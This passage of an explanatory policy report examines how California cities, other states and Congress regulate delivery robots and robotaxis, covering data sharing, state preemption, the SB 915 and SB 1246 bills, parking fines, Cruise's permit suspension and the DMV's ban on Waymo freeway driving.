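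Riders therefore depend mostly on the city's own rules. In principles that the City Council endorsed in November 2019, LADOT promised never to sell the data and to give it to police only with "a warrant, subpoena, or other legal process". A subpoena or other legal process can be much easier to get than a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause. LADOT also promised an annual report on who had requested and received data.

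### Robots report to the city, robotaxis to the state

San Francisco requires more data from delivery robot companies than Los Angeles asked of scooter companies. The Board of Supervisors required each company to hand over all its test data every month, including GPS data and photographs. Each company must also name the local businesses that use its robots and report every collision, malfunction, complaint, case of tampering and violation of the operating rules. An earlier draft required companies to share this information only when the city asked, but the supervisors made monthly reporting automatic.

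Requiring operators to share all their data is an easy rule to write, but it isn't very well targeted. Robots photograph people who never agreed to it, and the city would learn more from a simple log of blocked curb ramps, which would also intrude less on privacy. The rule also produced little data, because only one company ever got a permit.

Robotaxi companies in California report mainly to the two state agencies that license them. The DMV requires a report within ten days of a crash during testing. For years it also collected annual counts of how often a test car's software gave up control or a person took over. The Public Utilities Commission collects regular reports on passenger service. Cities can read what the agencies publish, but companies can ask to keep parts of their filings confidential.

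In January 2022, Waymo sued to keep parts of its DMV permit application secret after someone requested it under California's public records law. Those parts included how its cars handle certain conditions, when they call for remote help and how the company analyzes crashes. Waymo argued that these were trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. A Sacramento judge sided with the company the next month.

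The argument for confidentiality is reasonable for engineering details, since a rival could learn a lot from them. It is much weaker for the time and place where a robotaxi stalled in front of a fire engine, which anyone on the sidewalk could have seen. San Francisco's fire department had to compile its own list of such incidents, and the city couldn't calculate an incident rate without knowing how many miles the cars had driven in the same period.

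Company reports also have gaps. In 2023, for example, Cruise gave state regulators an incomplete account of a serious crash. A city that receives vehicle data directly has some chance of noticing when a report doesn't match the data.

The obstacle to cities getting robotaxi data is legal authority, since MDS can already carry that data. Sidewalk robot companies have been more willing than Waymo to share data with cities, according to Next City. They have more reason to share, because many of them need a city's permission to operate.

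### What the robots record for themselves

MDS covers where a robot goes, but the robot's cameras and sensors collect far more data, most of which stays with the company. Two proposed class actions filed in Cook County, Illinois, on October 9, 2026, accuse Coco and Serve of scanning customers' faces and hands without consent. Both companies deny the accusation, according to Oberoi's *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies of collecting customers’ hands and face*.

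The suits rely on Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before collecting a scan of someone's face or hand geometry, a company must explain in writing why it is collecting the scan and how long it will keep it, and must get written consent. One plaintiff, Mitchell Breidinger, received a DoorDash order from a Coco robot in September 2025. The other, Barry Schain, received three Uber Eats deliveries from Serve robots, the latest on October 4.

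According to the complaints, the robots' cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) take three-dimensional measurements of customers collecting their food, and scan passersby too. The complaints also allege that Coco shares data with OpenAI for AI training and that Serve licenses video and lidar data to other companies for the same purpose.

Coco says it has collected no biometric data in Chicago and so has shared none. Serve says it uses its sensors to navigate and that its systems aren't designed to identify people or create biometric profiles. But a robot has to measure the people around it to avoid hitting them, and the court may have to decide whether those measurements count as a scan of face or hand geometry if nobody uses them to identify anyone.

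The plaintiffs want $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. Unlike the California statute in Sanchez's case, the Illinois act lets ordinary people sue. In most states nobody could bring such a case, so a city would have to rely on its permit. The permit could require operators to blur faces, delete footage within days or get consent before using it for AI training. San José can already revoke a scooter permit immediately if the operator sells or shares confidential user data.

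### Did the data change any rules?

Guides to MDS give many more examples of what cities could do with the data than of what they have done. The best documented results are from Los Angeles, in the report that Reynolds sent to the City Council in July 2020.

LADOT had allowed each operator up to 10,500 scooters and bikes during the first year, most of them reserved for disadvantaged neighborhoods. The records showed that only one company had asked for the maximum and that none had put out more than 6,000 at a time. Citing ridership and crowding, Reynolds recommended a cap of 3,500 per operator, with increases for companies that served poorer areas well. The new cap would still have let eight companies put out 28,000 vehicles in total, more than the citywide peak of about 17,700.

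The records also showed that a Los Angeles discount had failed. The city had charged operators less for vehicles in disadvantaged neighborhoods to encourage them to put more there, but operators mostly chose neighborhoods next to busy areas and left others with no vehicles at all. Reynolds proposed instead to require any company that wanted to operate in Venice, Hollywood or downtown to keep 5 percent of its fleet in designated equity zones.

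The clearest physical result of data sharing is a protected bike lane on Seventh Street in Los Angeles. LADOT found that Seventh Street and Figueroa Street downtown had the most scooter and bike traffic, with 5,000 to 7,000 trips a month on each. It installed the lane in May 2020 for about $230,000, as part of a program that used permit fees to make busy streets safer.

Cities could have made all of these decisions using totals by street or neighborhood, without a permanent record of individual trips. The case for detailed records is stronger in enforcement. Reynolds proposed using MDS to find vehicles that broke a speed limit or entered a closed area, and giving the operator penalty points that would lead to fines and fleet suspensions. But the best-known penalty connected with MDS, Jump's suspension, was for withholding data rather than for a violation the data revealed.

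Cities have also learned about operators from complaints, without using MDS. Los Angeles residents made 844 requests about scooters and bikes through the city's complaint system between February and May 2020, and 29 percent of them concerned Jump. That share isn't adjusted for the size of Jump's fleet, but complaint data can still help a city decide which operator to examine first.

Reynolds estimated that Los Angeles would need about $3 million a year for staff, contractors, inspections and equipment to run the program. The city planned to recover the cost through fees. A small city with one operator and 200 scooters couldn't raise nearly that much, and might do better with a monthly summary and an inspector.

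Some cities now hope to use delivery robots to collect data on sidewalk conditions. Washington, D.C., requires its only robot operator, Robot.com, to report sidewalk problems by type and severity. The company recorded about 35,000 data points in 2025 across Washington and nearby Arlington, Virginia. The Los Angeles City Council requested a report on robot data in June 2026 and told its Bureau of Engineering to consult the city attorney for it. This is sensible because footage of a broken sidewalk can also show the people walking on it.

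Next City found that cities don't appear to have used this data so far to make sidewalks more accessible, except by adding three curb ramps on Abbot Kinney Boulevard in Venice. Coco noticed that missing ramps kept wheelchair users and its own robots from reaching some blocks, and worked out that three new ones would open up the whole area. It contacted the local council office, as any resident could, and the city added the ramps.

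With the analysis, Los Angeles didn't have to fix every corner at once, and it helped people in wheelchairs as well as Coco. But robots collect data where they deliver, mostly on busy streets with restaurants. If Los Angeles uses that data to decide which sidewalks to repair, it will still have to send people to inspect the neighborhoods where the robots don't deliver.

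## When can a state or the federal government overrule a city?

A city can cap a robot fleet, charge fees and demand data only while the state allows it. A legislature can usually end those powers with one statute, and Congress can override the legislature. But states rarely remove all local authority. Of the 26 jurisdictions with delivery robot laws in 2023, only West Virginia did. In the others, a few sentences in the law can determine what a city may still do.

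### What the statutes leave to cities

The Arizona Legislature's *Local authority regulations; peace officers* bars cities from regulating delivery robots in a manner "inconsistent with" the state's own robot law. A city may still keep the robots out of a specified zone, all day or at certain hours, to protect public health and safety. A local rule on something the state law doesn't mention might also be valid. But a court could treat the omission as deliberate and strike the rule down, as California's Supreme Court did with Stockton's car seizures.

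The Iowa Legislature's *Regulation by local authorities* (2026), a law dating from 2021, bars cities from adding taxes, fees, licenses or registrations for delivery robots, or extra requirements on their equipment, cargo or operating hours. A city may close certain roads and pedestrian areas to them, but only where the robots would "constitute a safety hazard".

Suppose a city in each state wanted to borrow some rules from California:

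| What the city wants to do | Arizona | Iowa |
|---|---|---|
| Close a crowded street to robots at lunchtime | Allowed, to protect health and safety | Doubtful, since cities can't add limits on hours |
| Close that street to robots all day | Allowed, to protect health and safety | Allowed only if robots would be a hazard there |
| Charge $200 per robot a year | Unclear | Barred |
| Require flags so that people can see the robots | Unclear | Barred |
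| Cap the number of robots | Unclear | Probably barred |

The unclear answers depend on the rest of Arizona's robot law and possibly on how a judge rules. An Iowa city could copy very little of San José's draft, which relies on a yearly permit, a fee for each robot and flags.

Iowa's law also makes the power to close streets harder to use. Cities elsewhere find out where machines cause trouble by requiring permit holders to share data. An Iowa city can't require a permit, so it would have to prove a hazard from complaints, police reports and its own observations.

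Pennsylvania's Act 106 of 2020 defines delivery robots as pedestrians and lets them weigh up to 550 pounds and travel at up to 12 miles an hour on sidewalks, according to Urbanism Next. This definition makes it hard for a city to argue that robots don't belong on sidewalks. A robot at both limits would have about 32 times the kinetic energy of the heaviest, fastest sidewalk robot that Los Angeles allowed in 2021. Companies don't have to build robots that large, but Pittsburgh had little power to keep such robots off its sidewalks when it ran its pilot.

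Texas went furthest in overruling its cities. A 2017 law, Senate Bill 2205, put driverless cars under state law alone and barred cities from regulating their operation. The state didn't create its own permit at the time, so a company that met basic conditions, such as having insurance, could run driverless cars without anyone's approval. A second law, Senate Bill 2807 of 2025, requires companies to get authorization from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before they carry passengers or goods commercially with no human driver. The department can suspend that authorization, but cities still can't issue or revoke one. Austin therefore had no permit to suspend when Waymo's cars failed to stop for school buses there.

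Texas has the most worrying form of preemption, because the state took away local rules eight years before it created a licensing system to replace them. Iowa's law is strict, but a slow sidewalk robot can do much less damage than a car.

### San Francisco challenges the state

California cities lack authority over robotaxis because the Vehicle Code restricts local traffic rules and two state agencies issue the permits. San Francisco first tried to change those agencies' decisions.

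In August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's and Cruise's paid service with no limit on their fleets. The city attorney, David Chiu, asked the commission to delay the expansion and hold another hearing. In December, he asked a state appeals court to review the decision and revoke Waymo's permit (Wessling, 2024, *Autonomous vehicle legislation withdrawn from California senate*). The city also wanted the commission to set safety benchmarks and require companies to report more.

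The city's fire department reported at least 85 incidents between January 2023 and February 2024 in which driverless cars interfered with its work. But state law gave the decision to the commission, so the city had to persuade judges that the commission's decision was unlawful, which is much harder than showing that robotaxis cause problems. Waymo kept operating, and by September 2025 it was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California.

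### The bill that would have let cities decide

In January 2024, Dave Cortese, a state senator from San Jose, introduced Senate Bill 915 to give cities direct authority over robotaxis. An early version would have barred any robotaxi service from starting in a place until the local government passed an ordinance authorizing it, according to a resolution supporting the bill by the San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2024).

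The bill was much weaker by the time it reached the state assembly. *SB 915* (2024), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Transportation, describes a version that applied only to cities of at least 250,000 people, of which California has about 15. A smaller city bordering one of these could adopt substantially the same rules. Cities could set "reasonable vehicle caps", restrict hours, limit fares, inspect the cars and fine companies for traffic violations, but they couldn't ban robotaxis that operated safely.

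The California Labor Federation and the California Professional Firefighters sponsored the bill. The Teamsters (2024), a union that represents many drivers, campaigned for it as a safety measure. Los Angeles, Oakland and the League of California Cities also supported it. Waymo, Tesla, Uber and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, opposed it, along with truck makers and many chambers of commerce.

Cities and disability groups were each divided over the bill. Norwalk, Danville and the California Contract Cities Association opposed it, even though it was meant to give cities more power. Disability Rights California supported it, while the National Federation of the Blind of California and the United Spinal Association opposed it.

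The committee's staff recommended removing nearly all the local powers. They argued convincingly against fare limits. Cities capped taxi fares because a passenger who hailed a cab on the street couldn't easily compare prices, but robotaxi apps show the price in advance. The staff also warned that cities free to set their own fines might use them to raise money, citing a New York Times investigation that found more than 730 American municipalities relying on fines and fees for at least a tenth of their revenue.

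The staff's case against limits on hours was weaker. They argued that such limits exist to keep tired drivers off the road, and that robotaxis don't get tired. But a city might also want limits on hours to keep robotaxis away from a school at dismissal time or a crowded street on a holiday.

The staff made a better point about fleet caps. A citywide cap limits cars even where there is no congestion, and the remaining cars crowd into the busiest areas, where passengers are easiest to find. The staff preferred congestion charges, which can vary by place and time. Those are probably a better tool, but a city that needs the state's permission to charge for road use can't adopt them on its own.

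The senate had passed the bill 26–9. Cortese withdrew it in June 2024, before the assembly could vote on it.

### What cities got in 2026

A blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, made the problem hard to ignore. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026). Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive himself. (The Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* turned this into about 1,500 stalled vehicles, but the figure counts stops, and one car can stop several times.)

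Cortese's new bill, SB 1246, left permits with the state and set rules for what companies must do when their cars fail. The California branch of the Service Employees International Union sponsored it. An early version would have required one remote worker for every five robotaxis. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars, though not all the cars would have been running at once. Local authorities could also have imposed a $1,000 penalty on a company whose drivable car blocked a lane for more than five minutes.

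The assembly committee's staff recommended removing both provisions. They thought a fixed staffing ratio would soon be out of date, and that no company could guarantee that a technician would get through city traffic in five minutes. The criticism of the deadline is fair, but the staffing question is harder because the research the committee cited found that people supervise best with about five cars and can handle up to nine for a short time. However, that research covered people who watch cars continuously, while Waymo's assistants mostly help when a car sends a request.

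Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 30, 2026. It takes effect on July 1, 2028. The final text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), includes these requirements:

- A company must immediately send a technician when one of its cars crashes or gets stuck and blocks traffic, or when an emergency official asks for one.
- If a shared failure immobilizes much of a fleet, the company must immediately tell the affected cities where its cars are.
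- The company must give the state quarterly records of stuck cars and response times, and the state must publish summaries for each company.

A city attorney can sue a company for up to $5,000 each time it breaks the dispatch and notification rules. The penalty is up to $10,000 for each car that interferes with an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. A judge sets the amount and can consider anything beyond the company's control. The money goes to the city.

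If each of the 31 calls during the blackout had concerned a different car that blocked an emergency for that long, San Francisco could have won at most $310,000 under the $10,000 rule. That is a trivial sum for Alphabet, Waymo's parent company. The duty to tell cities where the cars are will probably help more, because dispatchers could route ambulances around them.

The League of California Cities supported the bill so that taxpayers wouldn't have to pay for moving stalled cars. The title of its lobbyist's article, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026), slightly overstates how much power the bill gives cities. Cities can sue after a company breaks the rules, but they still can't refuse a permit, cap a fleet or choose where robotaxis go.

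California lets local officials restrict where robotaxis go in an emergency. A police officer, firefighter or dispatcher can tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. Such an order resembles the digital no-ride zones that cities use for scooters, but it lasts only as long as the emergency requires.

The state also gave itself some of the powers that SB 915 would have given cities. Under rules from April 2026, the Department of Motor Vehicles can reduce a robotaxi company's fleet, hours or service area, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke the permit. The state evidently came to see caps and limits on hours as useful, but it didn't want each city to set its own.

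### San Diego asks for a say

Waymo announced in November 2025 that it would bring its service to San Diego. In response, the board of the regional transit agency voted 12–1 to ask the legislature and governor for local control (KPBS (2026)). Sean Elo-Rivera, the councilman who proposed the request, focused mainly on drivers' jobs and said that corporate profit "must not come at the expense of people's livelihoods".

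On September 14, 2026, the San Diego city council unanimously urged the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars may operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). Trevellyan (2026) notes in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* that robotaxis had by then also been in the news for getting in the way of first responders.

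The resolution has no legal force and came two weeks after the legislature finished with SB 1246. San Diego's transportation officials were still asking for more control in November, after a ban on Waymo's cars on California freeways and an incident at a local trolley station (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

In September 2025, the head of Los Angeles's transportation department recommended that the city support any state or federal bill that favored local control of autonomous vehicles (Rubio-Cornejo 2025, *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles*). San Francisco took its complaints to the federal government in July 2026, after robotaxis caused traffic jams on July 4 (DiFeliciantonio 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

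### What Congress could displace

Congress could make much of the argument between California and its cities irrelevant. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would set federal safety standards for driverless cars, preempt state laws on them and let manufacturers leave out steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). An industry group that represents Waymo pushed for the bill, and unions opposed it. A House panel advanced it 12–11 in February 2026 (Briceno, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, 2026).

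*A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*, a summary on the news site AlgeriaTech, reports that the bill would override state and local rules that fully or partly prohibit driverless cars. In return, the manufacturer would have to prepare a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. States would keep control of registration, licensing and insurance.

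Under that description, New York's requirement for a human driver would be an obvious target, as would the requirement for a human monitor that the Minneapolis mayor vetoed. California's deployment permit might be another, because the state can refuse it. Rules on where a company may build a charging depot look safer, since they apply to land instead of cars. A fleet cap would probably end up in court, where a company could argue that a limit of, say, 500 cars is a partial prohibition.

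The BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year transportation funding bill, is narrower. It would set federal safety requirements for driverless commercial vehicles, mainly trucks, and could displace at least some state and local rules on them, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*. The House transportation committee approved it in May 2026. Most robotaxis are too small to count as commercial motor vehicles under federal trucking rules, so the bill would affect San Francisco much less than a city on a freight route.

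A third bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, has no major provisions on driverless vehicles, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). These bills all cover motor vehicles, so sidewalk robots would probably stay under state law. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Preemption could also reach well beyond vehicles, since a bipartisan draft in Congress would block state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

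### The case for letting cities decide

Woo and colleagues make the most developed argument for local authority. They start from how engineers design robots. How well a robot works depends on what they call its task environment, which for a delivery robot means the width of the sidewalk, the state of the curb ramps and the people nearby. Cities build and maintain most of that environment, so a city can sometimes fix a robot's problem more cheaply than an engineer can.

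On this view, a permit is part of the design process, and a state interrupts that process when it sets the rules in advance. Woo and colleagues would still have federal agencies supply technical expertise and states provide a framework and a backstop against serious harm.

Los Angeles added curb ramps on Abbot Kinney Boulevard after Coco's analysis. The protected bike lane on Seventh Street also came out of data from a permit program.

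But such examples are scarce. San Francisco had all the authority over delivery robots that Woo and colleagues could ask for, yet it issued only one permit. Most cities have used permits far more to limit machines and collect fees than to run experiments. A legislature that wanted to encourage the kind of learning Woo and colleagues describe could let cities regulate robots on condition that they publish an evaluation within, say, two years.

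The strongest evidence for local involvement comes from San Francisco's emergency services. The state didn't require companies with deployment permits to report stalled cars, so the city had to learn about them from emergency calls and social media posts. The stalls later led to major changes in the state's rules, including a requirement to report them. This shows that cities notice problems early, but not that San Francisco would have licensed robotaxis better than the state did.

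### The case for uniform rules

Companies most often complain about the cost of following many sets of rules. The history of scooter rentals suggests that companies can manage this cost when their machines stay in one city. Rental companies expanded across the United States while each city set its own rules, and MDS has made some of those rules easier to follow.

Robotaxis are different because they cross city limits. If four neighboring cities each inspected every car once a year, each car would go through four inspections without becoming any safer. If each city capped fleet size, a company would have to decide which city's cap applied to a car that picked up a passenger in Oakland and dropped them off in Berkeley. SB 915 would have reduced these problems by giving only large cities the power to regulate robotaxis and letting smaller neighbors adopt only substantially similar rules.

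California has already tried statewide rules for ride-hailing. The Public Utilities Commission regulated Uber and Lyft without capping the number of cars, and the assembly committee's staff credit this with making rides cheaper and easier to find. They also cite a 2018 report by San Francisco's county transportation agency, which estimated that the two companies accounted for a quarter of congestion citywide and 36 percent downtown. San Francisco got a large share of the ride-hailing traffic but had no power under the state rules to cap it.

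The companies' position changes with the level of government. In 2024 the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association urged California's legislators to trust the state's experienced regulators over its cities. In 2026 the industry was asking Congress to preempt state laws. One national rule is cheaper to follow than 50 state ones, so the change isn't necessarily hypocritical, but it is a reason to check whether a proposed uniform rule is also weaker.

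Another worry, supported by good evidence, is that cities will use safety rules to protect local drivers from competition. Elo-Rivera, who led San Diego's push for local control, chaired the transit agency's taxi committee and openly based his case on jobs. Unions sponsored both of Cortese's bills.

But moving the decision to the state doesn't solve this problem. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human safety operator in every driverless truck, and Governor Newsom vetoed both. Drivers' unions and the companies have influence in Sacramento as well as in city halls. A statewide rule mostly raises the stakes, because the side that prevails gets the rule it wants in every city in the state.

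The best argument for state or federal control is expertise. Few cities could judge whether a company's software will recognize a child behind a parked car, and having dozens of them hire engineers to try would be wasteful. A state agency can build this knowledge from every company's application and crash reports.

California's agencies didn't always use that advantage. To get a deployment permit, a company certified its own compliance with traffic law. The Department of Motor Vehicles allowed Cruise longer hours and higher speeds even after one of its cars crashed and injured two people in June 2022 and the company recalled 80 vehicles. In 2023, a Cruise car drove over a pedestrian, and the department suspended the company's permit 24 days later, when it discovered that Cruise hadn't shown it the whole video.

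Some decisions also require less expertise in software than others. A fire chief doesn't need to understand how a robotaxi plans its route to know that it shouldn't stop in front of the fire station. The state is better placed to decide whether a car can drive itself, and a city to decide which streets it should avoid during a parade, a fire or a school pickup. California lets cities keep robotaxis off certain streets only during emergencies. Extending that power to planned events and school hours would add little work for companies, since their cars can already follow such an order within two minutes.

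## What happens when an operator breaks the rules?

California can shrink a robotaxi operator's fleet or take away its permit, and cities can fine operators and impound their machines. Cities have imposed thousands of small penalties but very few large ones. The state imposed the penalties that most changed how robotaxi companies operate.

### Scooters and sidewalk robots

Cities punished scooter companies hardest at the start. San Francisco impounded more than 500 scooters in the spring of 2018, and Bird paid Santa Monica more than $300,000. In both cities, the companies had been operating without permission. Once companies held permits, cities had less need to seize scooters, because they could reduce a company's fleet or refuse to renew its permit.

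Suspending a permit can be slow, though, as Los Angeles found when Uber's appeal kept Jump's vehicles on the street for months.

Few cities publish totals for scooter fines, impoundments or fleet cuts, and nobody seems to keep a national count. The amounts in the permit rules don't show how often cities collect them.

There seems to be no public record of any city fining a sidewalk robot company or suspending its permit. This is weak evidence of good behavior, since San Francisco issued only one permit and San José had none to suspend. Los Angeles also sets a two-hour deadline, so a stuck robot can block a sidewalk for a long time before the company breaks a rule.

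### Thousands of parking tickets

A city can fine a robotaxi's owner for illegal parking even where the state controls the permit, because parking tickets go to a car's owner. San Francisco gave Waymo 589 parking tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in the first 200 days of 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fines from January 2025 through mid-July 2026 totaled $957,008, or about $115 per ticket.

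The fines don't seem to have improved Waymo's parking. At the 2026 rate, the company would get about 7,500 tickets by the end of the year, 80 percent more than in 2025. Its Bay Area fleet grew by about half in a year, from more than 800 cars to more than 1,200, which probably explains much but not all of the increase. Each car may also be making more stops, or the city may be checking them more closely. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that it was cooperating with the city and learning from its cars' mistakes.

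A single fault can cause most of an operator's tickets. In Austin, 64 of Waymo's 83 tickets came from one parking habit (Carscoops, *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit*, 2026). If the habit came from the software, one fix could have prevented about three quarters of the tickets. Fines work poorly in such cases if the company finds paying them cheaper than having engineers fix the problem.

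A robotaxi also has no driver to find a ticket left on the windshield. In November 2026, a camera recorded a Waymo driving around San Francisco with a ticket still on its windshield, as Maxwell (2026) reports in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*.

### The blackout and the Fourth of July

San Francisco's most disruptive robotaxi failures seem to have led to no fines. Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission that the power outage of December 20, 2025, affected nearly a third of the city and put out many traffic lights. Its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm. So many requests came in at once that they backed up, and the cars waited in the road.

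Waymo later updated its software to handle dark traffic signals better, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing that June. By then the DMV had acted against only two driverless-car companies, neither of them Waymo.

Waymo's cars jammed San Francisco's streets again on July 4, 2026. In a string of incidents that summer, cars stalled, ran out of battery and needed tow trucks (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). In July, federal regulators warned robotaxi companies that a car that can't interact safely with first responders "is a danger to the general public" (Law360, *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*).

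Mayor Daniel Lurie, who had let Waymo onto Market Street the year before, turned to Congress. On July 28 he appeared at a fire station with Kevin Mullin, a local congressman who was proposing a bill to set federal standards for keeping robotaxis out of emergency crews' way. San Francisco's transit and public safety officials also backed the bill, DiFeliciantonio reports.

On August 14, about six weeks after Waymo's cars jammed San Francisco streets on July 4, the state approved the company's expansion. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) accepted Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle, both of which the DMV had already approved. A passenger safety plan covers the people in the car, so reviewing one was an awkward way to deal with blocked intersections.

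California's legislature responded with SB 1246, which penalizes robotaxi companies when their vehicles block first responders (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*).

### A ticket with no driver to take it

Police normally ticket the driver, so California's police had no good way to cite a driverless car. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn and could do little except tell the company.

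A 2024 state law created a substitute called a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance, which police could issue from July 1, 2026. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out most of the process:

1. An officer who sees an alleged violation may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming.
2. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers, or gives it to an employee who comes to the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends it to the company.
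3. The company forwards the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. It has only 24 hours if the officer marked the car's behavior as dangerous.
4. The DMV reviews the incident (*New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*). It can ask the company for video and for data on the car's speed, braking and steering.

The notice carries no fine, and the violation brings no penalty unless the DMV decides to act, though a company can lose its permit for failing to forward a notice on time. This makes the notices more useful for finding patterns than for punishing a single mistake. For example, twenty notices about cars ignoring the same kind of sign would be a good reason to examine the software.

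The weakness is that the DMV relies on the company to forward the notices it receives from police. Police departments could easily guard against missing notices by sending the DMV a monthly list of those they issue. The DMV also doesn't appear to have published a count, so the public can't tell how many notices officers issued in the first five months.

The California DMV now also gets more data from the companies. Monthly reports began on August 26, 2026, according to its *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). When a car gets stuck in traffic and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away, the company must report how long it was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

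### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023, state regulators approved round-the-clock paid service by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Days later, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and stalled at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It didn't want to shut the company down, so it got Cruise to agree to halve its fleet.

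On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her 20 feet.

Cruise met with the DMV the next day and showed officials video of the crash. The DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. It received the full video on October 13. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that employees had tried to play the whole video but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it. The firm also found that the employees hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud.

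On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later.

The fines came much later and were small for a company of this size. The Public Utilities Commission collected $112,500 from Cruise for the incomplete disclosure. Cruise also agreed to pay federal safety regulators $1.5 million and paid a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. The three fines totaled about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise.

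Cruise never regained permission to run cars in California without a human driver. General Motors announced in late 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, and it now uses the technology in its driver assistance system. The company blamed the time and money needed to expand, along with growing competition. The DMV's suspension probably made both problems worse, because Cruise lost its most important market while Waymo kept operating there. But General Motors might have quit even without the suspension.

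The DMV gave both safety and misrepresentation as grounds for the suspension, so it is also hard to separate the punishment for the crash from that for the incomplete account. A human driver caused the first impact, and a company that reported the dragging immediately might have faced only a recall and a smaller fleet.

The DMV's other case was much smaller. In October 2021 a test car from Pony.ai, a self-driving company, hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV quickly withdrew the company's driverless permit. Federal investigators traced the crash to a rounding error that had shut off the car's self-driving system. Only three cars needed to be fixed, and the company had no paying passengers in driverless cars, so withdrawing the permit inconvenienced hardly anyone.

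### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars started driving past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. Its safety committee began a series of meetings on April 20 about one such event on April 11 and five on April 19, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. In all, there were more than a dozen such events in California and Arizona (Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026)).

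The software sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone, and sometimes steered the car into one because it prioritized avoiding another hazard. The car could then continue through the zone at speed, close to people working on foot.

More cars entered construction zones on May 18, and Waymo took its whole fleet off freeways the next day. One Bay Area passenger filmed a ride through traffic cones with what looked like police cars following. Waymo's safety board decided on June 8 to issue a formal recall, according to AutoConnectedCar's *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026). The recall covered 3,871 cars. Waymo began returning to freeways in late July, according to Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

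The problem recurred in early November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow everyone behind them, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on November 11, barring its driverless cars from every freeway in California, for both public service and testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026)). DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones despite "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the May incidents (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*).

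The DMV acted quickly this time. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the two incidents to November 5 and 6, while Maxwell dates the one involving the highway patrol to November 10. The DMV therefore took between one and six days to respond. But the order became public only on November 17, so passengers and road crews didn't know about it for almost a week.

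Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority (ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026)). The company said it wanted to "evaluate our performance" and pointed out that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026)). It kept running on ordinary streets and still tests on freeways with a trained employee in the car.

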